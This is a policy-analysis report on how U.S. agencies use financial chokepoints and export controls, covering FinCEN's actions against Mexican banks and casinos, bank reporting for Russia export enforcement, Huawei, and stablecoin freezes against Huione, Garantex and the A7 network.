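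CIBanco dropped its lawsuit on August 21, two days after FinCEN announced the second extension. Lawyers filed the withdrawal on behalf of Alvarez & Marsal, the administrator then running the bank, according to Mexico Business News' *CIBanco Drops Lawsuit Against US Treasury, FinCEN* (2025). The government had not yet responded, so no judge considered the evidence or the new law. The bank kept the right to sue again, though very little of it remained soon afterward.

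CIBanco's most valuable business was acting as a trustee, which in Mexico includes holding title to coastal homes for foreign owners. The bank Multiva took over the trusts, and BanCoppel bought the car loans. CIBanco lost its licence in October 2025 and went into liquidation. Most of Intercam went to the bank Kapital, and Vector's clients moved to the brokerage Finamex.

### What happened to ordinary customers

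FinCEN predicted that the effect on Mexico's economy would be "negligible", since CIBanco held 0.94 percent of the country's bank assets and Intercam 0.5 percent. That was probably right, but the effect on the economy is a poor measure of the effect on the customers of CIBanco's 200 branches and Intercam's 70. FinCEN expected other banks to take these customers, but its orders don't estimate how many people would have to move their accounts or what it would cost them.

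Other firms took most of them, which limited the damage. Mexico's deposit insurance also covers savings up to about 3.4 million pesos per person, so few ordinary depositors at CIBanco should have lost their money.

In 2026, customers whose accounts had moved to another firm could send dollars again, but those with claims on CIBanco itself depended on the liquidator. Suppose a retiree in Texas had $30,000 at CIBanco. After October 20, 2025, the liquidator could pay the retiree in Mexico, but no American bank could accept a transfer until April 16, 2026, when FinCEN allowed payments that the liquidator considers necessary to wind up the bank.

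The sales may also have moved some of the suspect customers to the buyers. FinCEN says Mexico took steps to keep the sale of CIBanco's assets from creating new laundering risks, but doesn't say what those steps were. FinCEN didn't publish the names of the Mexican chemical importers, so unless it shared them privately, a buyer reviewing thousands of accounts had no way to know which ones had worried FinCEN.

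Bank of America was fined in October 2026 for its own failures but stayed open, unlike CI Banco and Intercam. Mexicans noticed the contrast, and *Bank of America, Romano y el fantasma CI Banco e Intercam* (Yuste, 2026), a column published that week, recalled the two Mexican banks. The difference is partly legal. Sections 311 and 2313a apply only to foreign firms, and American regulators can order an American bank to fix its controls but can't order a bank in Mexico City to do so.

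### Ten casinos instead of a bank

In November 2025, FinCEN took a different approach in Mexico, proposing to use section 311 against ten casinos, most of them in the north-west (Federal Register, 2025). FinCEN believes that a criminal group controls the casinos and has used them for more than six years to launder money for the Sinaloa Cartel.

The proposal treats payments involving the ten casinos as a "class of transactions", an option that both laws offer, and doesn't declare any bank to be a concern. American institutions could not keep a correspondent account that a foreign bank uses for such payments, and would have to take reasonable steps to catch them. A Mexican bank that kept the casinos' payments out could keep its account, and its other customers could still send dollars.

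Targeting casinos is more precise than targeting banks, because a mistake by FinCEN then hurts one casino and its workers rather than every customer of a bank. Some banks may overcomply by dropping casinos that aren't on the list, but that does far less harm than closing a bank.

FinCEN needs different information for the two designs. To justify cutting off a whole bank, it should know how much of the bank's business is illicit and whether its managers are complicit or careless. It had only part of this information in 2025, and admitted that it hadn't independently examined the controls at CIBanco or Intercam. For the casinos, it needs to know who controls ten businesses and how to recognise their payments.

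The hardest part may be recognising the ten casinos. FinCEN confirmed several addresses from Facebook pages and gambling directories. An image from September 2023 shows a sign for a different casino, Copa Kabana, at the address of Casino Mirage, one of the ten. Five of the others are called Midas. A payment might also carry the name of an owner or a card processor, and screening software would miss it unless someone had added that name to its list.

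FinCEN could have tried the same approach on fentanyl. It knew of more than 20 Chinese companies that had shipped precursors, and it could have banned payments involving those companies and their Mexican buyers. The ban would have applied at all ten institutions the finance ministry mentioned, instead of at three firms. In the CIBanco order, FinCEN considered other special measures but not this option.

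A ban on the bank has some advantages over a list of suppliers. A list would tell the cartels which companies FinCEN had found, and it would do nothing about bankers who help launderers on purpose. If Intercam's executives were planning schemes with the Jalisco cartel, they could have replaced the listed companies with new ones. Chemical traders can also change names much faster than a casino can move. FinCEN would have to keep updating the list, but it could still use the correspondent banks' records to do so, because the Mexican banks' accounts would remain open.

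## Export controls: using bank reports to choose which firms lose technology

In Mexico, FinCEN cut off three financial firms, although it could have named the chemical companies that used them. For weapons parts, the United States usually names the companies that buy them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts these buyers on the Entity List, which cuts them off from controlled technology but not from dollars.

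To decide which buyers to cut off, BIS has to find out who is buying what, and for whom. Since 2022 it has asked banks to help. This is awkward because banks see payments rather than the goods that export rules cover.

### How a payment can point to a microchip

Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, explained in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS ‘Asking More’ of Banking Export Compliance Teams, Senior Official Says* (2024) why export controls are harder for banks to screen for than sanctions. OFAC's sanctions are mostly "binary", since a party is either on the list or not. But whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the user and the use, and a payment message may include none of these.

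A bank can notice a change in who pays a company. FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* describes an American maker of parts for fluid transfer systems that received wires from Russia between December 2021 and October 2022. That October, a company in Central Asia began to pay it instead. The Central Asian company may have been buying for the earlier customers in Russia.

In most of the cases FinCEN studied, the payment details didn't include the item, so bank staff inferred the likely goods from invoices, shipping documents and what they could find about each company's business. Suppose a trading firm in Kyrgyzstan, registered in April 2022, pays $90,000 to a Californian distributor of radio parts. The distributor's bank can see that the customer is new and that the seller's products have military uses. It can't tell whether the parts will end up in a missile or a telephone exchange,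 and it won't see the Moscow company that supplied the money if that company paid in roubles.

Customs records fill some of these gaps, because they list a product code, a weight and the firm that received the goods. An investigator with both kinds of record can connect the Russian payer to the Californian part, which neither record would show alone.

### Reports with a Russian label

On June 28, 2022, FinCEN and BIS asked banks to put a key term, FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS, in any suspicious activity report about possible evasion of export controls on Russia. The term lets analysts pull those reports out of the millions that FinCEN receives. In November 2023, FinCEN and BIS added a second term for evasion that benefits other countries.

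By July 12, 2023, FinCEN had 333 reports containing the Russian term, fewer than one a day. They described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity and named 1,795 people and companies. Of these, 976 had American addresses, 322 Russian, 130 mainland Chinese and 126 Hong Kong. Those with American addresses presumably include sellers who didn't know where their goods were going. Some of the transactions dated from 2016, long before most of the controls existed, so the $1 billion is a poor measure of illegal trade.

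In May 2023, Axelrod said that one in three reports with the Russian term had been "directly useful and actioned by us in some way", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Recent Export Control Enforcement Actions 'Just the Beginning,' BIS Official Says* (2023). If that share held for all 333 reports, BIS used about 110. By November 2024, BIS's published figure was 13 percent, but this covered all the reports it had reviewed, so it doesn't show that the Russian reports had become less useful.

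"Actioned" is also a loose term, covering reports that contributed to a new investigation, an existing one, a proposed Entity List addition or some other measure. BIS gave no breakdown. Axelrod did say in a statement published by FinCEN that BIS had used the reports to put parties on the Entity List. *Export Enforcement*, BIS's review of 2024, counts more than 340 additions that the agency's enforcement staff had nominated that year, but doesn't show how many began with a bank report.

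Bank reports contributed to some listings, but the public record doesn't show how many. It also doesn't show how many of those companies BIS would have found anyway from seized shipments, customs data or intelligence.

BIS couldn't use many of the reports about "purely foreign" transactions, where nothing connected the payment to the United States. This is a serious gap, because the last few steps of a smuggling route are often purely foreign. If a Hong Kong dealer buys American chips from a warehouse in Shenzhen and sells them to Moscow for yuan, American banks may never see a payment.

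### Finding Russia's middlemen

The United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom drew up the Common High Priority List, which has 50 product codes for goods that Russia needs to make weapons, from integrated circuits to computer-controlled machine tools. The list is short enough for banks to ask customers whether they export anything on it. In October 2024, BIS issued export control guidance recommending that banks find out which new customers export goods on the list, and check those customers' buyers against lists of companies that had shipped such goods to Russia.

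Officials seem to have relied heavily on customs records to find the middlemen. *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes State Department analyses of these records. Chinese intermediaries supplied Russia with more than $2.3 billion in high-priority goods between the invasion and January 2024, all made by producers in the United States and partner countries. A summary by the FREE Network, a group of economics institutes, attributes 56.3 percent of Russia's imports of battlefield goods to mainland China, 19.3 percent to Hong Kong, 5.7 percent to Turkey and 4.2 percent to the UAE.

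Several experts told GAO that when the government sanctions one middleman, others take its place. BIS tried to slow this replacement in 2024 by listing addresses as well as names. It chose 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey used by hundreds of shell companies that had diverted more than $130 million in high-priority goods to Russia. A smuggler can't avoid the restrictions by registering a new company at the same address, but the restrictions also cover honest traders who happen to be registered there.

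Most of the American sanctions still fell on Russians. CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem* puts the non-Russian share of designations under the Russia authority at 17 percent, concentrated in China, the UAE and Turkey. But in 2024 the United States added more Chinese parties than Russian ones to the Entity List, 263 compared with 147, even though it put 1,706 Russians on OFAC's main list (CNAS, 2025). One likely reason is that American rules already restricted exports to the whole of Russia, so listing a Chinese middleman makes more difference than listing a Russian factory.

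### Threatening the middlemen's banks

The December 2023 executive order gave officials a way to reach middlemen they hadn't found. It let OFAC punish foreign banks that served Russia's military industry, even unknowingly, as Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) explains.

A bank in Istanbul can't inspect the goods behind a payment, so it is likely to refuse more business than the rules require, as banks did with North Korean customers after 2005. Washington needed less surveillance of its own because it had given the job of monitoring customers to foreign banks whose records it often can't see.

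According to ThePrint, Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo said banks' compliance departments took the order seriously. In February 2024 the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, which many Russian importers used to pay Chinese suppliers, had stopped serving Russian clients. There are no good public figures on how many payments banks refused, or how many of those were for weapons parts.

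Prices give only weak evidence. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that the premium Russia pays China for high-priority goods did not rise immediately after the order. If the refusals had suddenly made these goods scarce, the premium should have jumped. However, a Russian importer might have paid an agent a large commission to get the money through, and that wouldn't necessarily appear in the price on a customs form.

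Funke and Wende (2025), in *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia*, are more optimistic about such measures. In their three-country trade model, targeted secondary sanctions impede Russia's imports of critical technology. But the model simulates evasion and the response to it, so it can't show what this order did.

The evidence is better for earlier financial measures. Jiao estimates that, after the first round of Russian disconnections from SWIFT, exports to Russia fell by 24.0 percent from the EU and 53.1 percent from the United States, on top of the direct effect of export controls. Chinese exports to Russia fell by only 4.59 percent. The disconnections therefore reduced exports much more from places where governments were already restricting trade than from China, which became Russia's main supplier.

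Threats also reduced legal trade. Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) found that trade fell many months before governments sanctioned it, and that some trade governments never sanctioned also fell. The researchers estimate that expected escalation reduced Russia's imports over 2022 and 2023 by about a month and a half's worth.

### Fewer parts at higher prices

GAO puts world exports of high-priority goods to Russia at $12.2 billion in 2021, $7.3 billion in 2022 and $8.2 billion in 2023, in 2024 dollars. *How to Leverage the Financial System for Strengthening Export Controls on Russia* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024) puts the 2023 figure at $12.5 billion, which would mean that the controls had barely reduced the trade. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so researchers rely on substitutes, which can give very different totals. Vlasyuk, a co-author of the 2024 paper,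 and colleagues wanted banks to monitor this trade and block illicit payments.

Later figures suggest the controls had more effect. Using exports reported by Russia's trading partners, Risinger and Hilgenstock found that Russia's imports of these goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period. Direct exports from the sanctioning countries had almost disappeared. China's share rose from 25–30 percent before the war to around 75–85 percent.

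Counting products gives a gloomier result. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found in *Working Around Sanctions* that non-sanctioning countries had fully made up for the loss of a third of sanctioned products and two thirds of strategic ones. Total value could still have fallen a lot if the products Russia couldn't replace were the expensive ones.

The shift in trade also varied by product. By 2025 China supplied 95 percent of Russia's static converters, which change one form of electric current into another, and had replaced nearly all the volume that the sanctioning countries had supplied. Much of the trade in processors and other integrated circuits moved to Hong Kong. Risinger and Hilgenstock think this could mean the chips still come indirectly from Western and allied producers.

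Russia generally paid more for the goods it did get. In *From sanctions to price surges*, Korhonen and Simola (2025) found that prices of sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, even when the goods came from countries that had not imposed sanctions. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) and Fortune (2025) also compare prices for Chinese and Turkish goods.

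| What the comparison covers | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese high-priority goods in 2025: price to Russia against price to China's other customers | About 300 percent higher | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
| High-priority goods from all suppliers: price to Russia against world price | Under 50 percent higher for most of the war | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
| Chinese export-controlled goods: price change from 2021 to 2024 | Up 87 percent for Russia, 9 percent for other countries | The Moscow Times |
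| Turkish sanctioned goods: price to Russia against other exports | 25 to 55 percent higher | Fortune |
| Microelectronics: price to Russia against pre-invasion price | More than double on average | Commerce Department estimate in GAO |

A premium of 300 percent means that Russia paid four times as much as China's other customers. Not all of that is due to sanctions, since Russia already paid a premium in 2021 and may buy better models. The second row is probably a better guide to the overall burden. Even a modest premium means that the quantity of goods falls by more than their value. If spending halves while prices rise by 30 percent, the quantity falls by a little over 60 percent.

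It is hard to say whether this counts as success, because the American agencies never set a target. GAO has recommended that they set one. By May 2025, the State Department's economists had stopped analysing the measures against Russia because of a lack of resources.

### One set of payments, two kinds of denial

FinCEN's study of Iran's shadow banking in 2024 shows how the same payment records could be used to choose which companies to cut off from finance and which to cut off from technology. Besides the oil money, FinCEN found about $413 million that went to companies suspected of buying technology for Iran. Companies in Oman received 44 percent of it, companies in Hong Kong 25 percent and companies in mainland China 13 percent. About 87 percent of the money came from likely shell companies, and the suspected buyers paid almost exclusively electronics and technology firms.

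In one example, a likely shell company in Hong Kong sent about $60 million to eight suspected buyers in Oman and Qatar between January and May 2024. OFAC could designate the Hong Kong company, which would leave the eight buyers needing another source of funds. BIS could put the buyers on the Entity List, so Iran would need new firms that suppliers were willing to deal with. BIS could also write privately to the American suppliers. In 2024, it sent more than 40 letters warning companies about risky foreign parties.

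FinCEN doesn't say that any of this happened because of the $413 million. It describes a February 2024 OFAC action against two Hong Kong front companies that bought turbine engines and other parts for Iranian attack drones, but doesn't connect it to the payments in the study.

The data are also better suited to choosing whom to cut off from finance than whom to cut off from technology. FinCEN's $500,000 minimum makes sense for oil but could miss many purchases of parts. A $60,000 order for chips would not appear, although it might matter more to a drone factory than a much larger shipment of pumps.

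### Huawei: from a bank fraud case to a chip ban

The Chinese telecoms company Huawei is the best-known case in which financial evidence came before a technology ban. The case began in 2012 and 2013, when Reuters reported that a Hong Kong company called Skycom had offered embargoed American computer equipment to Iran's largest mobile operator, and that Skycom had close links to Huawei.

HSBC, which handled payments for both companies, asked Huawei about the reports. In August 2013, Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, told an HSBC executive that Skycom was just a business partner. American prosecutors later alleged that Huawei controlled Skycom and that HSBC had cleared more than $100 million of Skycom's payments through the United States between 2010 and 2014.

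HSBC had a strong reason to cooperate because it settled an American case over its own sanctions and money laundering failures in 2012 and remained under supervision. Reuters reported in 2019 that the bank had investigated its Huawei business and given the results to the Justice Department. The payment records showed that dollars had moved for Skycom. To prove fraud, prosecutors also needed evidence of what Huawei had told the bank, including Meng's slides from the meeting.

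Prosecutors unsealed the charges in January 2019. Huawei pleaded not guilty, while Meng admitted in a 2021 agreement that she had made untrue statements to HSBC. In May 2019, BIS put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List and cited the indictment, including the charge that Huawei had caused banks to provide services to Iran without a licence. The payments therefore supplied part of the legal basis for the listing, but they probably weren't the main reason the US government wanted to restrict Huawei, since a congressional committee had already called the company a security threat in 2012.

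The listing alone didn't stop Huawei from getting advanced chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, could keep making chips that Huawei designed because they contained little American content. In May 2020, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, and it tightened the rule that August. The rule covers certain foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. TSMC relied on American equipment, so it stopped supplying Huawei in September.

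The evidence of Iranian payments shaped the first listing but had no bearing on this step, which did the most damage. To cut off the chips, officials needed to know which factories made them and whose machines those factories used, and the records of Skycom's account at HSBC didn't contain that information.

Huawei's revenue fell by about 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold Honor, its budget phone brand. The company used up stockpiled chips and bought less advanced ones under American licences. In August 2023, it released a phone with a processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC using a process about five years behind TSMC's. By 2024, its revenue was close to the 2020 level.

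Some foreign suppliers also kept shipping. Between September 2020 and September 2024, the German company Bosch sent Huawei and its affiliates about $72 million in sensors and car software that the foreign direct product rule covered. BIS announced a $36 million penalty in June 2026.

### Why losing a supplier differs from losing a bank

Export bans take effect more slowly than bank cutoffs, which stop a front company from making its next dollar payment. A factory that loses its supplier of machine tools can keep using the ones it has. Russia bought most of its computer-controlled machines from the sanctioning countries before 2022, and many are presumably still in use. The ban starts to hurt when factories need spare parts or want to expand.

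Replacing a supplier can take much longer than finding another bank. Huawei needed about three years to get a competitive phone processor made in China. Russia found new suppliers of machine tools faster because China already made them. Machine tools are the only category of high-priority goods in which Russia's imports have risen since the controls began, though by 2025 Russia was paying China a premium of nearly 300 percent for them. But when a replacement is good enough, the original supplier's government loses much of its power over the buyer, and lifting the ban may not restore that power.

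For advanced chips, the hub is a manufacturer like TSMC, which knows its direct customers but not necessarily who ends up with the product. GAO notes that manufacturers don't have to know all the customers for their goods after the first sale. A New York bank, by contrast, has another chance to check whenever a dollar payment passes through it.

The licensing office is also a hub, because a company that wants to supply a listed buyer has to tell BIS what it plans to ship and to whom. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for SMIC and Huawei, while BIS granted 16 in the last nine months of 2025. The Trump administration published the comparison to criticise its predecessor, but the change is large even allowing for the different periods. Companies that expect a refusal may stop applying,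 which would leave BIS knowing less about what the listed buyers want.

BIS also sends officials to check where exported goods go. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, but only 54 took place before shipment. The rest came too late to stop the shipment, whereas a bank can freeze suspicious money that is still in an account.

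## Cryptocurrency: public transaction records and frozen stablecoins

A New York bank that clears dollars can both see a payment and stop it. In cryptocurrency, different parties usually hold these two powers. Hardly anyone can stop a Bitcoin payment, although anyone with an internet connection can look it up.

Each cryptocurrency runs on a blockchain, a ledger of transactions that many computers store and update together. On the largest blockchains, the whole ledger is public. Each entry lists the amount, the time, and the addresses of the sender and receiver. An address is a string of letters and numbers that works like an account number, except that anyone can create as many as they want without giving a name. A bank's records, unlike the ledger, include names, but they cover only the payments that pass through that bank.

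Nobody can block a bitcoin address, because no company issues bitcoin. A stablecoin is a token with a fixed price, usually because a company holds a dollar for every token it issues. Many issuers can freeze their tokens and have sometimes done so at the request of law enforcement, according to FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025). An exchange, where customers trade and store cryptocurrency, can also freeze what they store there. Governments can order issuers and exchanges to freeze funds, or put addresses on a sanctions list.

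### From addresses to owners

One person may use thousands of addresses, so analysts try to work out which ones have the same owner. This is called clustering, and for Bitcoin it relies mainly on two rules of thumb. The first is that if a single transaction spends money from several addresses, one person probably controls all of them. The second is that change belongs to the payer. Bitcoin received in one payment has to be spent whole, like a banknote, so someone who received 1 bitcoin and wants to pay 0.3 gets about 0.7 back, often at a new address. If analysts can tell which address got the change, they can add it to the payer's cluster.

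Both rules can fail. Some software combines many strangers' payments into one transaction, which makes the strangers look like one owner. Analysts can also mistake the recipient's address for the payer's change address, and one such mistake can merge two large clusters. When Meiklejohn and colleagues tried a simple version of the change rule in *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), it put the exchange Mt. Gox and the drug market Silk Road in the same cluster. Conversely, a careful owner who never mixes two sets of addresses appears to be two people.

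An exchange's cluster holds many customers' money, so it identifies the exchange but not the customer. The first rule is also of little use on Ethereum and Tron, the blockchains that carry most stablecoins, because a payment there normally comes from one address.

It's hard to say how often commercial tracing tools make mistakes. In the American prosecution of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a service for hiding the source of bitcoins, an investigator at the tracing firm Chainalysis said in 2023 that she knew of no scientific evidence on the accuracy of the company's software. The judge admitted the tracing evidence anyway, and a jury convicted Sterlingov.

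### How Tether freezes an address

Suppose a scammer persuades a retiree to send 200,000 USDT, the dollar stablecoin issued by Tether. The scammer then moves it to a second address, which now holds 900,000 USDT from several victims. Anyone, including a detective, can follow both transfers on a free website.

The detective asks Tether to freeze the second address. Tether's staff check the request and add the address to a blacklist in the token's software. The change needs more than one signature, so one employee submits it and others approve it. From then on, the software rejects any attempt to send USDT from the address. Tether can later destroy the frozen tokens and issue new ones to the police or the victims.

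Scammers can also use the public ledger. The first signature on a freeze is a public transaction that contains the address, so a program could watch for it and empty the address before the others sign. In 2025, the compliance firm AMLBot found that about $78 million had left addresses between the first signature and the freeze since 2017. In one example, the gap was about 44 minutes. On Tron, 170 of 3,480 blacklisted addresses, just under 5 percent, moved money during the gap.

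AMLBot measured the delay from the first signature. The wait between the detective's request and that signature isn't recorded on the blockchain, and there seems to be no public measurement of it. It could well be longer than the delay AMLBot measured, since Tether has to check that the request is genuine.

The $78 million is small compared with the roughly $3.3 billion that, by AMLBot's count, Tether froze at more than 7,000 addresses from 2023 to 2025. Circle, which issues the second-largest dollar stablecoin, froze about $109 million in the same years.

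In April 2026, Tether froze $344.2 million in two wallets attributed to Iran's central bank, one of the company's largest freezes, Bitcoin Magazine reported. The U.S. Treasury Department says that Nobitex, Iran's largest exchange, helped the bank get hundreds of millions of dollars in stablecoins to prop up the rial. Tether can freeze the stablecoins it issues. It could not have frozen bitcoin, but bitcoin's price moves too much to be used to support the rial. Treasury Secretary Bessent later put the total of seized Iranian cryptocurrency at about $1 billion, a figure that may include Tether's freeze, according to Bitcoin Magazine.

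American law is also giving stablecoin issuers less choice about freezes. The GENIUS Act of 2025 requires the issuers it covers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order, and a proposal by FinCEN and OFAC would subject those issuers to anti-money-laundering rules.

### Three networks that moved on

The US government has acted against three large cryptocurrency networks since the start of 2025. Each time, it published the sums that had been traced, and some of the business continued elsewhere.

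| | Huione Group | Garantex | A7 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum traced by the US government | At least $4 billion in illicit money | Over $100 million tied to illicit actors | More than $17 billion through A7's sub-agents |
| Total business | At least $49 billion through its marketplace since 2021 | At least $96 billion since 2019 | $91.5 billion by January 2026, by A7's own count |
| Main American measures | Section 311 ban in October 2025 | Sanctions in 2022, seizure of its websites in March 2025 | Sanctions in August 2025 and October 2026, and a proposed ban on transfers |
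| Known relocation | To Tudou Guarantee and H-Pay | To Grinex, with about $9.3 billion moved in four months | No figure yet for the latest action |

Huione Group is a Cambodian conglomerate that included a payment company, an exchange and an online marketplace where merchants sold money laundering services to scammers. The U.S. Treasury Department says Huione laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, itemised about 9 percent of that total: $37 million from North Korean thefts, $36 million from investment scams and $300 million from other scams.

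FinCEN proposed a section 311 ban in May 2025, and the final rule took effect that November. The ban covers correspondent accounts, so Huione has a harder time turning tokens into dollars at a bank, but anyone can still send USDT to a Huione address. Tether could stop such transfers, and had frozen $29 million connected to Huione's marketplace in July 2024. By January 2025, Huione had its own stablecoin, USDH, which it advertised as impossible to freeze.

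Telegram, the messaging app where the marketplace operated, closed it by blocking its channels in May 2025, days after FinCEN's proposal. The marketplace then sent its customers to Tudou Guarantee, a competitor it had said in December 2024 it was buying a stake in. The tracing firm Elliptic found in June that payments to Tudou's merchants had risen to about the level of Huione's before the ban, so nearly all of the business may have moved within weeks.

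Huione's payment company moved more slowly. Cambodia had already revoked its licence in March 2025. FinCEN's *Proposed Amendment to the Definition of Huione Group* (2026) reports that a company called H-Pay had obtained a licence by June, and that its signs had replaced Huione Pay's at the headquarters and several branches by November. A journalist who contacted a Huione hotline was told to use H-Pay's app.

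H-Pay's customers rushed to withdraw their money around the start of December, and a note on the headquarters door offered them a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan". The run came within weeks of the ban taking effect, but local journalists had also just exposed H-Pay's links to Huione, so it's hard to say which frightened the depositors. Cambodia reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence too, in April 2026.

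FinCEN now wants the ban to cover any "successor entity", meaning anyone who takes over Huione's assets or carries on its business under a new name. This would save FinCEN from writing a new rule for each new name, but banks would still have to identify each one. FinCEN concedes that it doesn't know how many successors will appear or how often.

### Garantex becomes Grinex

OFAC sanctioned the Russian exchange Garantex in April 2022. Investigators had traced over $100 million in its transactions to illicit actors and darknet markets, including nearly $6 million from the ransomware gang Conti, according to The Record's *US updates sanctions on Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex*. The exchange stayed open for almost three more years. American prosecutors say it changed its operating addresses daily so American exchanges wouldn't recognise and block them.

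In March 2025 the United States, Germany and Finland seized Garantex's websites, and more than $26 million was frozen, The Insider reported. Garantex said that Tether, a stablecoin issuer, had blocked its wallets, and it suspended trading. Sanctions against dealing with Garantex had been in place for three years, but the exchange stopped only when Tether froze its tokens and police seized its websites.

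Garantex soon resumed business by moving its operations and customers' funds to Grinex, a new exchange in Kyrgyzstan, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department of the Treasury imposed sanctions on Garantex*. Customers got their money back through A7A5, a stablecoin pegged to the rouble. A Kyrgyz company issues it and its reserves are at Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned Russian bank, so an American request to freeze A7A5 would presumably fail.

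About $9.3 billion in A7A5 moved through Grinex in four months, according to Financial Times figures that The Insider quotes. This is turnover, not the amount of money that left Garantex. About 12 billion A7A5 tokens were in circulation, worth roughly $150 million, so each would have changed hands about 60 times on average. Some traders were probably moving the same tokens back and forth. Even so, Grinex was clearly more than a small remnant of Garantex.

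### The A7 network

A7, the Russian company behind the token, runs a much larger payment business. Ilan Shor, a Moldovan oligarch and convicted fraudster, heads the company. According to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026), A7 uses companies called sub-agents to make payments for sanctioned clients look like ordinary trade. A7's users include Iran's Revolutionary Guards, so the Treasury acted against it as part of Operation Economic Outcast.

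OFAC had already sanctioned A7, Grinex and the token's issuer in August 2025. The EU banned all transactions in A7A5 that October, and Britain extended its own sanctions to the wider A7 network in May 2026, according to PISM's *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*. A7 kept operating after the American sanctions, claiming over 30 shell companies, more than 10,000 customers and about 1,500 transactions a day, according to the *A7 Investigation Letter* (2026) from Senator Bennet's office. In January 2026, A7 claimed more than 2,000 transactions a day.

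On October 1, 2026, OFAC designated the network as a transnational criminal organisation. FinCEN proposed a rule against its sub-agents that would ban any transfer of funds, as the orders against the three Mexican firms did. FinCEN found that the sub-agents had handled more than $17 billion between January 2025 and June 2026. A7 claimed to have handled $91.5 billion by January 2026, about 13 percent of Russia's foreign trade transactions in 2025. If this figure is accurate, FinCEN identified less than a fifth of A7's business, even though FinCEN's count ran five months longer. But A7 has a reason to exaggerate, because it sells its services to nervous importers.

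The gap may also reflect how A7 works. Its token is on a public blockchain, but a sub-agent that pays a Chinese supplier from a bank account leaves a record only at the banks. Alongside the proposal, FinCEN published an alert to help banks recognise and report such payments, so it was evidently still looking for more of them. Nobody has yet published an estimate of how much business A7 has lost since October.

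### Naming people

Tracing a payment leads to an address, but OFAC needs a person or company to put on its list. In 2025 it designated two Iranian financiers, Alireza Derakhshan and Arash Estaki Alivand, and more than a dozen people and firms in Hong Kong and the UAE. The Treasury alleged that the two men had arranged the purchase of over $100 million in cryptocurrency for Iranian oil sales and moved it through front companies in several countries, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The blockchain would show the transfers, but not their connection to oil or the two men's role in arranging them.

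BitBank, an exchange that OFAC designated in September 2026, was easier to link to a person. U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Digital Asset Exchange Enabling the Iranian Regime* says that the financier Babak Zanjani controls it. OFAC had sanctioned Zanjani and two other exchanges, Zedcex and Zedxion, in January. Journalists had also been looking at those two exchanges, which, according to OCCRP's *US Sanctions Family of Iranian Tycoon in Crackdown on Alleged IRGC Crypto*, claimed to process billions of dollars a day while telling British authorities that they were dormant.

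The Treasury accuses BitBank's network of moving hundreds of millions of dollars in bitcoin to the Revolutionary Guards, according to Israel National News' *Treasury cracks down on Iranian crypto network* (2026). Tether could freeze the central bank's USDT, but bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze it, so the designation works only if exchanges and other businesses recognise BitBank's addresses and refuse its money.

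### What an issuer gains by watching

If Tether dismissed all its analysts, it could still freeze the scammer's 900,000 USDT. The detective, a tracing firm or the retiree's niece could send it the address, and anyone at Tether could check the payments on the public blockchain in a few minutes. A New York bank that stopped monitoring its payments would lose much more, because few outsiders could tell it what it had missed.

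On a public blockchain, the power to freeze funds is scarcer than information about payments. An issuer that also traces payments knows little more than its rivals about where the money went, because they can read the same ledger. Tether still needs this information to choose which addresses to freeze, but it can get it from others, so it gains less from producing the information itself. Whether the information and the power to cut people off are worth more together than separately is a different question that needs a formal test.

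In 2024 Tether set up a joint unit with the Tron network and the tracing firm TRM Labs to find and freeze criminal funds. A joint unit can shorten the wait before the first signature, but it doesn't remove the delay that AMLBot measured, which arises inside Tether because more than one person has to sign.

### The names are harder to get

To learn from the ledger who is paying whom, someone has to connect at least one address in a cluster to a name, perhaps by making a small test purchase, searching a seized computer or demanding an exchange's customer records. Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs have built large collections of these labels, which they sell but mostly do not publish.

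FinCEN's case against Huione suggests that the labels are valuable even to a government. The final rule takes the marketplace's $49 billion total from Chainalysis and much of the description of its merchants from Elliptic. FinCEN can issue subpoenas and read classified intelligence, so it may have known this already and cited the companies because it could publish their findings. But it wrote that Huione's businesses shared so much cryptocurrency infrastructure that it was hard to tell which one had made a given transaction.

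FinCEN cited shop signs, licence registers, and a logo with its two laurel wreaths removed as evidence that H-Pay was Huione Pay under a new name. It said it also had non-public information, which could include blockchain analysis, but much of the published evidence came from Cambodian reporters who had visited the branches.

Labels also go out of date. If an exchange changes its addresses every day, as Garantex allegedly did, everyone can see the new addresses, but only someone who recognises them can block them in time. A party with both the best labels and the power to freeze funds would have an advantage over its rivals, much as a government does with bank records.

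The US government is closer to that position than people who have only the public ledger. It can demand customer records from American exchanges, and it obtained copies of Garantex's servers, including the customer database. But it passed up a chance to get more names in 2026, when FinCEN withdrew a recordkeeping plan that would have applied to cryptocurrency as well as bank transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

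## Network experiments: how much does knowing the network add to the power to cut?

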